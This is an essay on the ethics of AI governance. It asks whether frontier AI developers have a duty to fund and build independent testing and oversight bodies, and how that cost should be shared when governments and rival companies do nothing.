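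A developer that tests its own model properly before release is meeting a first-order duty. When it supports a bill that would bind its rivals, or helps found a standards body for the whole industry, it is trying to meet a second-order duty. A careful company may fail at the second-order duty by doing nothing to get others to be careful. A company may also campaign for regulation while releasing models it has barely tested, which is worse because it fully controls its own releases but not what Congress does.

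Second-order duties also apply to companies that train no models. A cloud provider could refuse to rent computing power to a developer that skips its tests, and an insurer could charge that developer more. Caney's distinction gives some reason to spread the work of oversight beyond developers.

### Companies in countries without good institutions

Philosophers of business have argued over these duties for more than twenty years, mostly as they apply to multinational companies in poor countries. The business ethicist Nien-hê Hsieh has given two main arguments. Both draw on *The Law of Peoples*, in which Rawls argues that well-ordered societies have a duty to assist societies too burdened to set up decent institutions.

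Governments of rich countries would normally carry out the duty of assistance, but Hsieh argues in *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations* (2004) that under some conditions a limited form of it falls on companies that operate in developing countries and whose owners live in rich ones. He also derives obligations on human rights, labour standards and the environment from a right to protection against arbitrary interference. *A Rawlsian Dual Duty Of Assistance* connects the duty of assistance with Rawls's earlier work by treating it as a case of the natural duty of justice, and adds a duty to help maintain good institutions abroad. On that view, helping to found a foreign testing institute and then ignoring it would not be enough.

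In *Does Global Business Have a Responsibility to Promote Just Institutions?*, Hsieh (2009) starts from the duty not to cause harm, which almost everyone accepts. In a country with working courts and inspectors, a company can usually avoid causing serious harm by following the rules. Without them, it could poison a river without breaking any law, and might never find out. Hsieh concludes that where a host country lacks decent social and political institutions, the multinationals operating there have a responsibility to help create them.

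Some critics accept the conclusion but doubt that the premise supports it. A company can avoid harming people by cleaning up its own factory or by leaving the country, and neither requires it to improve anyone's courts. Florian Wettstein, another business ethicist, therefore looks for a positive duty. According to Valentini's *Human Rights, the Political View, and Transnational Corporations*, he argues that large corporations can affect the basic workings of a society without effective challenge, and that this political power gives them primary responsibility for human rights.

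Others want to keep companies out of this business. Hsieh (2021) quotes a United Nations framework that calls companies "specialized economic organs, not democratic public interest institutions", whose responsibilities should not simply mirror those of states. One can also object that a foreign company has no right to meddle in a country's politics, an objection Hsieh tries to answer in the 2009 paper. It applies to a rich democracy too, where a company that redesigns public institutions is meddling with voters who can run their own. (Whether a company may do so is a separate matter from whether it must.)

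The UN's worry limits Hsieh's argument but does not defeat it, because a company can help establish an inspectorate without running one. The objection about leaving the country is more damaging, and it also applies to AI, since a developer could always avoid the harm by not releasing the model.

### The argument for AI developers

Put together, these ideas give an argument that an AI developer has a duty to help build oversight institutions.

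1. People lack a vital protection against the dangers of frontier AI.
2. The state that ought to supply this protection will not supply it in time.
3. A developer can help to supply it.
4. The developer can bear the cost.
5. Anyone who can help to supply a vital protection that is missing, at a bearable cost, has a duty to do so.
6. So the developer has a duty to help.

The conclusion does not follow from the first four premises without premise 5, which is easy to overlook. Premise 5 is close to the second part of Rawls's natural duty.

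Public bodies already do some evaluation and oversight of AI, but Americans have no compulsory outside test and no authority that can act on the result. Anyone would count protection against being killed or injured as vital, and models have already broken into outside systems during tests. It is less clear that outside testing would provide that protection. Government testers have found problems that developers then fixed, but this does not show that a compulsory test would prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could accept that testing is sensible but deny that it is vital.

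The federal government has so far failed to supply these institutions, mainly because the White House is unwilling and Congress is deadlocked. O'Neill concentrated on states too weak to act, and Hsieh on companies in countries that lack good institutions. Their conclusions do not automatically apply to the United States, which is rich and powerful and already tests frontier models.

In her essay on transnational corporations, Valentini works with the "political" view of human rights, which gives political bodies the primary responsibility for securing them. On her version, an agent has this responsibility only if it has the capacity to secure the rights and something like a state's authority and sovereignty. A company in a lawless region can come close to meeting the second condition, because it may control most of a worker's waking hours and no government is strong enough to interfere. It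 then takes on primary responsibility in the areas it controls, such as working conditions, pollution and security, though Valentini would not make it responsible for local housing. But if a capable state fails to pass or enforce the necessary laws, she holds that the state itself has primary responsibility.

So American developers do not become responsible for the federal government's job when it declines to do it. Valentini's example of low taxes also suggests that when a capable state falls short, justice requires people to push for its reform first. A developer that takes the natural duty seriously should therefore support a decent law before it designs a private regulator. It can hardly lobby against such a law and then cite the lack of one as its reason for building a private regulator.

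But the government's responsibility protects no one while the government ignores it. Valentini compares outsiders to strangers who come across a neglected child. The parents remain responsible, but strangers who can help without unreasonable sacrifice should do so, even though they owe the child less than the parents do. Similarly, a developer might pay for temporary testing while a bill is before Congress. Paying for testing, even for a year, would not make the developer the regulator, just as helping the child does not make a stranger its parent.

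The literature on weak states applies more directly to people outside the United States. The government of Ghana may be willing to protect its hospitals from an AI model that breaks into computers, but it has little power to make a Californian company open that model to inspectors. Ghana's state is weak compared with the developer, and O'Neill and Hsieh asked what companies should do in such cases. Ghanaians also cannot vote in American elections, so it is a poor answer to tell them that voters chose not to regulate. Still, none of this gives American companies a right to decide on Ghana's behalf how much risk is acceptable.

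Whether a developer can help depends on the job. Many organisations could pay for testers, including universities, charities and governments, but unless a law compels access, only the developer can let them examine an unreleased model. A single developer cannot make its competitors submit to tests or punish them if they fail. Williams complains that "capacity to remedy an injustice" is vague, since most remedies take years and many people, and almost anyone can contribute something. The premise that developers can help is therefore strong if helping means giving access to their own models, and much weaker if it means founding an effective regulator for the industry.

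**Can the developer bear the burden?** Money is probably the smallest part of it. AVERI, the audit think tank, sought $13 million to run for two years, a small sum for a large developer. Delays and the risk of leaking secrets could do far more harm, especially if competitors accept neither. Valentini thinks a company's duties to protect people's rights should not require it to put itself out of business. This sets only an upper limit, because a company can lose a great deal of profit and still survive. It doesn't settle how much a developer should give up when others do nothing.

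### Whether ability is enough

The main objection is to premise 5, that being able to help creates a duty to help. Valentini points out that Bill Gates could pay for food, shelter and sanitation in a poor village, but few people would say he violates the villagers' human rights by not doing so. People would say that of a government that neglected the same village. In her view, someone must be able to help to have a duty to help, but being able to help does not create that duty.

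Williams adds that deciding who must act by their ability to do so can be unfair. Someone who saved carefully would have to help, while someone who wasted his money would not, even if he caused the trouble. This approach also ignores other claims on the money. A company could wrong its employees, customers, suppliers and lenders by spending on a good cause what it owes them. In AI, ability alone would make any rich organisation with good engineers, such as a bank, about as likely to be chosen as a developer.

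Defenders of Rawls could reply that premise 5 already limits how much a person must sacrifice, and that Gates may well have a duty to help even if he violates no right by refusing. This reply is reasonable, but it is a large concession. If the duty is only one of beneficence, the developer can choose among good causes and might decide that malaria nets save more lives than AI audits. People exposed to its models could ask it to accept outside testers but could not demand it.

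A better reply is that the developer creates the risk. In Williams's example, a crowd at a burning building would look first to the firefighter, whose role is to go in, and next to the strongest person present. But if they learned that someone in the crowd had started the fire, they would push him to the front. Under what Williams calls the participation principle, those who took part in causing or continuing an injustice have a responsibility to remedy it. An agent may take part as a perpetrator who intends the harm, a collaborator, a bystander who could have stopped it, or a beneficiary.

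On this basis Williams proposes an order in which agents should act. Those who have the role come first, then those who participated, starting with the most involved, and then everyone else in order of ability. In a genocide, the typical company is far down the list. In a famine, it is somewhat higher, but still well below other agents unless it hoarded food or otherwise helped cause the shortage. When companies exploit workers, they come directly after the state. They must help put things right, promote institutions that would prevent further exploitation, and change their own practices in the meantime.

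Frontier AI looks more like the exploitation case than the famine. The developer trains the model, decides when to release it and earns money from it. A university that could host a testing institute has done none of these things, so the duty to create oversight institutions should fall first on the developer. Chipmakers, cloud providers and investors also profit, so the duty should fall on them after the developer. A developer whose lobbying blocked a testing law would have both created the risk and prevented the institution that should have controlled it.

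The fit is imperfect because Williams mostly discusses injustices that have already happened, while much of the case for AI oversight concerns harms that may never happen. But he counts risky and negligent practices as corporate wrongdoing, and it would be strange if someone storing petrol in a crowded building had no responsibility until a fire started. Misuse is a more serious complication. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid, the criminal is the perpetrator and the developer contributed without intending to. How much the developer is to blame depends on what it could have foreseen, and testing is one of the main ways to find out.

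The objection to Hsieh applies here too, since a developer could meet its duty not to harm people without building any institution, either by testing carefully on its own or by keeping a dangerous model off the market. The second option is open to it, and a developer that stops training frontier models has no further duty on this ground. Careful private testing is less satisfactory, because the people who bear the risk cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, and the developer profits from judging itself leniently. A company that imposes a serious risk on strangers seems to owe them some assurance that they, or somebody they have reason to trust, can check. If no public body provides such a check, the developer has to help create one or stop imposing the risk.

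Valentini, following the political theorist David Karp, makes a similar point about companies in lawless regions. They choose to operate there, so they cannot complain that the responsibilities are too heavy. Companies that train frontier models also do so by choice. Developers sometimes answer that if they stopped, less careful competitors would take their place. That may be a reason to continue, but not to continue without outside checks, and a developer that believes its competitors are reckless has even more reason to want checks that apply to everyone.

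The appeal to risk gives the public a claim on each developer to open its own models to competent outsiders and to stop resisting laws that would require this. It gives much less support to a duty for Anthropic, say, to pay for testing Meta's models, because Anthropic did not create the risk from those models. That duty would have to rest on the natural duty of justice or on beneficence, both of which limit how much a developer must sacrifice.

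## How much one company owes when governments and rivals do nothing

A developer may accept that it should help build outside oversight but not know how much to spend on it. In an invented example, an independent testing body costs $100 million a year, and five developers agree that $20 million each would be fair. Two of them then refuse to pay, and the government does not make them. If the other three pay $20 million each, the body is $40 million short. To cover the full cost, they would each have to pay about $33.3 million.

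Companies often pay for their own supervision even in countries where the state does its job. Drug companies, for example, pay fees that fund much of the US drug regulator's work. This weakens the objection that even the first $20 million is more than a company owes because the government should be paying. A government that does nothing is mainly withholding its power to make every company pay.

When someone does more than their fair share because others have not done theirs, philosophers call it "taking up the slack". The political theorist David Miller points out in *Taking up the slack* (2013) that the problem also arises with fishing quotas, world poverty and cuts in greenhouse gases.

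### A fair share and no more

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy treats helping others as a shared project in which the group has the duty and each member owes a fair share of it. He thinks that share can be large, but that it should not grow because other members don't do their part. On his view the three companies owe $20 million each, and the missing $40 million is the fault of the other two.

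The hardest case for Murphy involves two drowning children. Jane and John come across them, and each could easily save one, but John walks away. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, thinks Murphy would say that Jane need not save the second child, which few people can believe. On the milder reading in Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, Murphy allows that his principle may not cover some special emergencies but applies it to recurring ones. The cost of testing comes every year, so it looks more like a recurring emergency, and Murphy's limit would probably still protect the three companies.

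Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise a further objection. Suppose ten adults could each save one of ten children, but one adult quickly saves them all. Nobody thinks the other nine still have a duty to save a child. What a person owes therefore depends on what others have done, at least when they have done more than their share. Murphy could consistently answer that a duty may lapse when nothing is left to do, but does not grow when others fail to do their share. The only reason for this view is fairness among the rescuers, who should not have to do more because others failed. The blog post *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people in need should not suffer for others' failings either, and that they have far more to lose.

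Miller reaches a similar limit with a different argument. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), he imagines that states have agreed on fair cuts in emissions and that some of them break the agreement. He denies that the others may then reduce their own cuts to the average. If they did, the average would fall, and they would have to reduce their cuts again until everyone matched the worst state. A state that exceeds its quota also harms people, whatever other states do. But he does not think that the compliant states must cut further to make up the difference, because that would be unfair to them and would give the defaulters a reason to do even less. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Miller adds in later work that defaulters are moral agents, not obstacles like a fallen tree, so the responsibility stays with them. He still thinks that a bystander has a humanitarian obligation,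 but not a duty of justice, to save the extra child.

Miller's one exception is that the consequences might outweigh fairness if the world were close to a tipping point. This exception is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about whether a catastrophe is close. A company could owe almost any amount or nothing extra, depending on whether it believes one is. Outside tests might help settle the disagreement, but nobody has funded them.

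Miller also considers states that say they will comply only if others do. He thinks this is wrong in principle but sometimes acceptable as a tactic. A state may bluff, or make part of its emissions cuts and wait for a rival to respond. If the tactic fails, it still owes its full share. An AI company could likewise announce that it will pay only if its competitors pay, but on Miller's view it would have to pay the $20 million whether or not they did.

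That conclusion assumes the money would do some good. A testing body may need a minimum budget, whereas every cut in emissions helps a little. If $60 million pays for a smaller body that tests three companies' models, the three should fund it. If the body cannot open for less than $100 million, they would be wasting their money. Valentini's argument about pointless sacrifices would then excuse them from paying, but not from declaring that they are ready to pay.

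### A duty to do more

The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that people can have a duty to take up the slack when others don't do their share, even though this is unfair to them. What the three companies owe the public is separate from what the five companies owe one another. The two that refuse to pay are treating the other three unfairly, but the public had no part in that, so the unfairness is no reason to leave people unprotected.

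Finley (2023) writes in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that Karnein would count the unfairness against the defaulters, for instance when working out what compensation they owe. Each of the three would then pay $33.3 million now and could claim back $13.3 million, making $40 million in claims altogether. Finley agrees that defaulters wrong both the people they fail to help and those who have to cover for them.

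Karnein's view is hardest to accept when companies regularly refuse to pay their share. If four refuse, the fifth faces the entire $100 million every year, with no court in which to recover the $80 million it paid for the others. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people will be more tempted to hold back if they expect someone more conscientious to step in. Finley answers that they still do wrong if someone does. But he admits that he has no reply if Cohen's point is only about psychology, and with companies it mostly is, because a finance director who knows that a rival will pay is unlikely to feel much pressure from a claim that nobody can enforce.

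Finley gives a real example in which one country's extra effort saved many lives but did not produce a lasting arrangement. After a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, Italy used its navy to run a search and rescue operation, which Finley credits with saving some 200,000 people in the year it lasted. Italy found this too expensive and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU's border agency replaced the operation with one that critics said concentrated on border control, and thousands of people continued to die or disappear at sea.

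Horton takes a position in between. He agrees that it is unfair to ask for more than a fair share, even under a rule that applies equally to everybody. A prison warden who breaks the same promise to every prisoner is still unfair to each of them. But unfairness comes in degrees, and it counts for little when the extra burden is small and a life is at stake. It may be decisive when the burden is large. Horton offers no formula, so a board would have to use its judgement. An additional $13.3 million seems modest for a large developer if the testing is any good, while an additional $80 million a year is a much stronger ground for complaint.

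Any such limit gives the defaulters an excuse. Suppose $25 million is the most anyone can reasonably ask of a company. The three willing companies then pay $75 million in total, and the body is $25 million short. Each defaulter can say that if it alone had joined, the three would still have paid $25 million each, so its refusal cost them nothing. Finley discusses the same excuse in a rescue case and rejects it. Each refusal contributes to the unfair result, much as each vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. The excuse also leaves out the public, which would have had a fully funded body if either defaulter had paid.

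These arguments about helping do not limit the duty to avoid harming people, which each developer owes in full. A developer therefore cannot test its own models less thoroughly because its rivals are careless. Only the cost of testing everyone else's models counts as slack left by others, and the three companies could reasonably pay less than all of it. Money also can't secure access to every model, since the two companies that refuse to pay will probably refuse to let the testers in too.

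### Dividing the bill

Equal shares are easy to calculate, but they are fair only if the companies are roughly alike. The next table divides the same $100 million in four ways. The companies and figures are invented. A sells the most but spends nearly everything it earns. B is in the middle on every measure, and C is small and cautious. D belongs to a rich conglomerate. E earns little and gives away powerful models with few safeguards. D and E are the two that refuse.

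| Basis ($ million) | A | B | C | D | E | Gap if D and E refuse | A, B and C pay, if they fill the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Risk created | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Revenue | 40 | 25 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 53.3, 33.3, 13.3 |
| Ability to pay | 10 | 20 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 60 | 25, 50, 25 |

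Charging by risk applies the principle that the polluter pays. Miller defends that principle in general terms because it discourages pollution and holds agents responsible for their effects on others. It also fits the main reason to think developers owe anything, which is that they create the danger. But nobody can measure the risk from each company's models very well until a testing body exists. Charging by risk also depends heavily on E, which has the most to lose by joining.

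Revenue is a rough measure of how much a company benefits from selling AI, and accountants already check it. If obligations were based on revenue, A would owe a lot for being popular, even if its models were the safest, and E would owe almost nothing for models that anyone can download and misuse.

The ability-to-pay principle assigns the most cost to those who can most easily bear it. Miller is wary of a simple version of this in climate policy. He would exempt very poor countries and ask the rest to bear an equal cost per person, because a rich country can fairly ask why it should pay more for having succeeded economically. D could say the same about its $55 million. Miller also suggests calculating costs from an earlier starting date, so that countries get credit for emissions they have already cut. A testing body could similarly credit a developer that had been paying outside evaluators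 for years.

Each company can find a principle that suits it. A does best under ability to pay, B, C and D do best under risk, and E does equally well under revenue or ability. Miller observes that states negotiate the same way, choosing whichever fair-sounding principle costs them least. He thinks principles still have some use, because no one can seriously propose that everybody else should pay. A reasonable compromise would be to start with revenue, because the figures exist, and move towards risk as the tests produce results. If E could not then afford its share, it would have a good reason to stop releasing models that need so much testing.

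### Shareholders' money

Shareholders may say that the money is theirs, not the company's. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the owners, who generally want as much profit as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who spends their money on a social cause is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, without having been elected to do either.

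Friedman's argument allows a developer to spend money on oversight when the company benefits enough. If a testing body is worth $60 million a year to the developer, because customers trust its products more or an accident becomes less likely, paying $50 million a year for it is a good investment. The spending may also be justified because the owners accepted it when they bought their shares. But if the company could get the same benefits while others paid, Friedman's executive would have to let them pay, unless law or custom forbade it. His argument also depends on a government setting the rules, so it is a poor defence for a company that is trying to prevent the government from setting any.

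The philosopher Joseph Heath agrees that companies should normally seek profit. He argues that society lets them do so because competition for profit usually leads them to make what people want at a low cost. Competition doesn't have this effect when a company can gain by harming strangers or exploiting what its customers don't know. Heath therefore holds that companies must not profit from such market failures, even where the law allows it. In *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006), he also says they should not oppose regulation meant to correct these failures.

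Both kinds of failure occur in frontier AI. A model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers harms people who never bought it, and buyers can't easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. On Heath's view, the cost of controlling these risks comes out of profits that the developer had no right to make, so shareholders have no grounds to complain about it. But Heath does not ask companies to do good works in general, so A would owe the full cost of testing its own models and describing them honestly, and nothing for testing E's. His conclusion is fairly close to Miller's, but it doesn't depend on a theory of fair shares.

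Heath's position is hard on a company whose rivals avoid these costs, but their conduct doesn't entitle it to become careless.

### Why rivals stay out

Suppose again that the body costs $100 million a year and is worth $60 million to each of the five developers, whether or not they pay for it. Together they would get $300 million of value for $100 million. The next table shows, in millions of dollars a year, why it still isn't easy to get them all to join.

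| Companies paying | Each pays | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | none left |

If all five companies pay, each is $40 million better off than with no body. But a company that drops out saves its $20 million and keeps the $60 million benefit, because the other four still gain by continuing. A second company can then raise its gain from $35 million to $60 million by leaving, and a third from $26.7 million to $60 million. The remaining two gain $10 million each. Both stay, because if either left, the other would lose $40 million by continuing alone, so the body would close and both would get nothing. None of the three outsiders wants to join, since joining would reduce its gain by $33.3 million.

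Two companies therefore sustain the body, and the other three benefit without paying. Each payer's net benefit is a sixth of what each of the others gets. Any of ten possible pairs could pay, and each company would prefer not to be in the pair that does. If they all wait for someone else to go first, the body may never exist. If the body were worth only $30 million to each company, at least four would have to pay. At $15 million each, it would cost more than it was worth even if all five paid.

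In the example, outsiders enjoy the full benefit, but they would get less of it if buyers started to insist on tested models. The example may also overstate the value to each company, because most of the people a testing body protects are not that company's customers.

### What happened in the laboratory

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested this logic on people in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. They put players in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had money to keep or contribute to a common pot. A contribution returned less than its value to the contributor but more than its value to the group, so each player earned the most by keeping everything, while the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

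Before contributing, the players could set up an organisation to punish free riders. Each player first said whether they were willing to join. The willing players then learned how many others were willing and voted on whether to form it. It was formed only if they all agreed, and they split its cost equally. Everyone then decided how much to contribute. The organisation fined any member who held money back, but it had no power over players who had stayed out.

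If players care only about money, the theory predicts that, as with the five developers, just enough of them will join to make the organisation worthwhile, and the rest will benefit without joining. But by the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of the groups were forming an organisation, and about three quarters of the organisations included all four players. Total contributions were higher and steadier than in control groups that could not form an organisation, and the players were better off even after paying for it.

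The players managed this partly because they often refused to set up an organisation that left someone outside, even when the members would have earned more with it than without it. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these refusals to a dislike of unequal rewards. If the two willing developers in the table above shared this dislike, they would vote against the body and give up $10 million each rather than let three rivals gain $60 million each. Such refusals make full membership more likely, but they also increase the chance that nothing gets built.

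Larger groups did much worse. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, ran a similar game with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that an organisation containing a given fraction of the group was equally profitable at every group size. Groups of eight and twelve almost never formed one. Somebody nearly always refused to join, and usually at least one of the others would not go ahead without the holdout. Requiring a unanimous vote makes this worse. If each member had a 10 percent chance of objecting, three members would agree 73 percent of the time, but eleven would agree only 31 percent of the time. The Joint Commitment has six signatories, so it falls between the group size that usually succeeded and the sizes that almost never did.

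*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (2019), a survey of 20 years of such experiments, finds that almost all institutions improve cooperation once players adopt them, but that players do not always adopt them. This gives reason to hope that a testing body could improve cooperation, but much less reason to hope that companies will found one.

These results may not apply to companies, for several reasons. The players had equal resources and did not compete for customers. A developer that pays for testing while its rival does not may lose sales as well as money, which would make it even less willing to tolerate free riders. The players could also practise for 20 rounds, whereas companies may found an industry body only once. The organisation in the game detected every breach and punished it automatically, which no real body can do when a company deliberately runs a safety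 test badly. Finally, the outcome affected only the players, and nobody in the experiment represented the public, which has the most at stake in AI but no vote on whether developers set up the body.

It is also unclear whether companies dislike unfairness as much as people do. Executives answer to shareholders, who might put $10 million ahead of fairness. But organisations sometimes behave like the players. Kosfeld and colleagues mention that when the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the Americans. Five years later, an official advisory council told the Dutch government not to stick too tightly to the protocol's targets, partly because large countries had not ratified it.

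### Build alone, slow down or lobby

A developer that cannot persuade its rivals to join could still build the body alone. In the example, it would pay $100 million for something worth $60 million to it, and its competitors would benefit without paying. None of the fairness arguments clearly requires this, though Karnein's or Miller's exception for a looming disaster might. A much smaller arrangement, in which outsiders test only the developer's own models, is easier to justify because it costs less and the developer owes it anyway.

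A developer's duty not to harm people includes holding back a dangerous model until outsiders have tested it, whatever rivals release. Slowing all its research in the hope that others will follow is a larger sacrifice with a less certain result, because customers and staff may move to a less careful company. Miller's tactic of going partway could be useful here. A developer might delay a release by a month and say publicly what would persuade it to wait longer. An agreement between rivals to delay together would raise questions under competition law.

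The developer could also offer its rivals a contract under which the body opens only if all five companies sign. A company that stays out would then get nothing instead of $60 million, so it should sign and take its $40 million. But the threat may not be believable, because once one company has refused, the other four could still gain $35 million each by going ahead, and the holdout knows it. The laboratory players' stubbornness would help here, because people who really will walk away from an unfair deal are more likely to get a fair one.

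Lobbying is the only one of these choices that can make an unwilling rival pay. It costs less than building the body, but it is slow and may fail, and people can be harmed in the meantime. Rivals also have more reason to support a law before anyone funds a body voluntarily. If no body exists, a law that made all five developers pay $20 million each would leave each of them $40 million better off, so on these figures they should all support it. Once two companies are funding a body, the same law would still save those two $30 million a year each, but it would cost each of the three free riders $20 million, giving them a reason to oppose it. A developer in this position should therefore have its own models tested at once and press for the law before it offers to pay for everyone else.

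## Whether a company may do a regulator's work

A developer that pays to test its rivals' models may be generous, but paying for a job does not give anyone the authority to do it. Suppose the police rarely visit a certain street, and one rich resident hires guards. She may have them watch her own gate, and her neighbours' gates if the neighbours ask. If the guards start to fine people for bad parking, the neighbours will want to know who gave her the right, and the fact that the parking rules are sensible would do little to answer them.

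Developers that set up an oversight body are in a similar position. A legislature, or an agency that answers to one, normally decides how much danger a product may pose to the public. Philosophers disagree about whether a company may ever make such decisions, and about what would make them acceptable to people who had no say in them.

### The Kantian objection

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli makes the most thorough case against private bodies doing public work in *The Privatized State* (2020), a book about governments that hand tasks such as running prisons or deciding who gets welfare to private organisations. Her argument builds on Immanuel Kant's theory of freedom and has six steps.

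1. People who live close together can get in the way of one another's plans, so each of them needs rights, which protect a space for acting on one's own decisions.
2. Somebody has to settle where one person's rights end and another's begin.
3. If a private person settles this, everyone else depends on that person's "unilateral" will. They are then not free, even if the person is kind and leaves them plenty of options.
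4. Only an "omnilateral" will, one that is reciprocal, public and properly representative of all citizens, can settle rights without making some people depend on others. It takes a state to express such a will.
5. Private organisations that do public work also make decisions that affect people's liberty, because no contract covers every case.
6. They cannot make those decisions in a public way. The people subject to them are therefore back where they would be without a state.

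Cordelli objects that people's rights become "systematically dependent on the merely unilateral will of private actors" (quoted in Maffettone's commentary on *The Privatized State*).

Step 3 is the hardest to accept because it makes private decisions objectionable even when they harm nobody. Cordelli (2024), in a reply to her critics also titled *The Privatized State*, defends it with the example of a philanthropist who gives to a poor family. The donations only add to what the family can do, but its plans now depend on someone who may stop giving for any reason and whom it cannot hold to account. With ten donors, the family could escape a bad one more easily, but it would still depend on the will of private individuals.

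Cordelli also imagines voters who tell lawmakers to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. The lawmakers pass it only because rich donors have promised them favours. The law creates the jobs, but the donors never deliver the favours. She thinks the lawmakers still carried out the donors' will, not the public's, because the donors' wishes were their reason for acting.

A private standard for AI could have the same fault. Suppose an industry body forbids exactly the releases that Congress would have forbidden, but does so because its founders expect the rule to hurt a competitor. The public gets the rule it would have chosen, but only for as long as the founders' interests match its own. Nobody can know the founders' motives for certain. Cordelli has the same problem with public officials, so she looks for arrangements that make good reasons more likely, such as secure jobs, a duty of loyalty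 to the public and limits on lobbying. An AI standards body whose staff expect to work for a developer next year would do badly on this test.

Competition between private regulators does not remove the problem either. Maffettone suggested that if twenty firms assessed claims for benefits and claimants could choose among them, the claimants might have more power than they would at a government office. Cordelli replies that this only multiplies the private wills on which they depend. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a similar idea for AI in *Regulatory Markets*, where governments would require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. (The paper lists Hadfield at OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Clark at Anthropic.) They agree that relying too much on self-regulation leaves AI companies unaccountable to democratic demands, and the legal requirement would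 supply some of the public authority that Cordelli wants. But developers would choose the regulator, and the people a model might harm would have no choice, so competition would do even less for them than for Maffettone's claimants.

The objection fits AI developers imperfectly, because Cordelli writes mainly about governments that outsource their work. A company that runs a prison at least has a contract with an elected government, which a self-appointed AI body lacks. But the AI body can't lock people up as the prison company can, and it can do little to anyone who neither joins it nor depends on it. It doesn't decide anyone's rights when it tests a model at the developer's request. The objection applies when the body decides which risks other people must bear or which companies can reach the market.

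A developer that releases a model with no outside check already decides the first of these alone. So a Kantian who objects to an industry body must also object to the present arrangement, which is at least as private.

Cordelli allows private organisations to keep working temporarily where the state has withdrawn, provided they are committed to ending the arrangement. This permission falls short of full legitimacy. It resembles Kant's view that people without a state may provisionally claim rights, and even use force, if they are trying to bring a state about. On Cordelli's view, an AI developer could run a testing body while pressing for a public one, but would lose its permission if it lobbied against the law that would replace the body.

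*Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, raises the objection that civil servants also make policy that no voter has approved, so they face much the same challenge as private contractors. Cordelli accepts much of this. She would have experts continue to write the rules, but let juries of randomly selected citizens veto rules that ignore what was raised at public hearings. A private AI body could copy this procedure. On her account it would still be private, but its founders would at least no longer have the final say over its rules.

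### Government first

Thomas Ferretti, who works on business ethics and AI, ranks government above self-regulation without relying on Kant. In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* (2022), he defends a division of moral labour in which governments secure justice, while companies mainly obey the rules and support the institutions that make them. He gives three reasons for this, both there and in Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*.

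Governments can settle controversial questions democratically. Facebook uses software to select which posts to remove as hate speech or propaganda, and since people disagree about where free speech ends, Ferretti doubts that a company should choose the principles for removing them. Governments can also compel everyone to comply, and they can gather information and coordinate the work more efficiently than many separate companies.

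His first two reasons carry over easily to frontier AI. People disagree about acceptable risk at least as much as they do about hate speech, and a member of a voluntary body can leave when a rule becomes expensive to follow. His efficiency argument is weaker. A government could probably do better than several rival private schemes, but only if it has staff who understand what the developers send them.

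Ferretti concludes that a company's first priority should be to improve public regulation, by supporting binding laws and giving lawmakers the information they need. Self-regulation is permissible only where this is "not possible". Read strictly, that condition would forbid self-regulation nearly everywhere, because even a deadlocked Congress might pass a law one day. It seems more sensible to let a developer regulate itself while it supports public regulation, as long as the private scheme does not take money and attention from the effort to pass a law.

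### Companies as political actors

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo think that business and government no longer keep to separate jobs. In *The new political role of business in a globalized world* (2011), they observe that many companies have taken on social and political responsibilities that the law does not require. They think a theory of corporate responsibility should address this new role, which they and others call political corporate social responsibility.

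*Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) defines political corporate social responsibility to include taking part in public deliberation and collective decisions, and providing public goods, where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to. The word "unwilling" matters for AI because it means that a company may have a political role even in a rich country whose government could act but chooses not to. Scherer and colleagues, however, have in mind especially places where the government is absent, corrupt or repressive.

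The theory doesn't permit a company to govern just because nobody else does. In *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation* (2006), Palazzo and Scherer argue that obeying national law and pointing to the general benefits of capitalism no longer make a company legitimate. It needs moral legitimacy, which it earns by justifying its conduct in public debate. Scherer's lecture *Towards a Political Conception of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011), about an article he and Palazzo published in 2007, takes the standard from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under this standard, a rule is legitimate only if it could be based on a rational discussion among the people it may affect, so a good result does not make up for a bad procedure.

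Their model is the Forest Stewardship Council, which runs a certification scheme for timber. After governments failed to agree on standards for protecting forests at a United Nations conference in 1992, a group of companies and campaigning organisations founded the council in 1993. Its members, who range from IKEA to indigenous peoples' groups, vote in three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests. Voting power is balanced between the chambers so that companies cannot outvote everyone else. Separate organisations certify the timber.

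In an AI body on this model, groups representing hospitals, software maintainers or people in other countries could have as many votes as the developers, and the developers could lose a vote. It would not be enough for the founders to read everyone's comments and then write the standard themselves.

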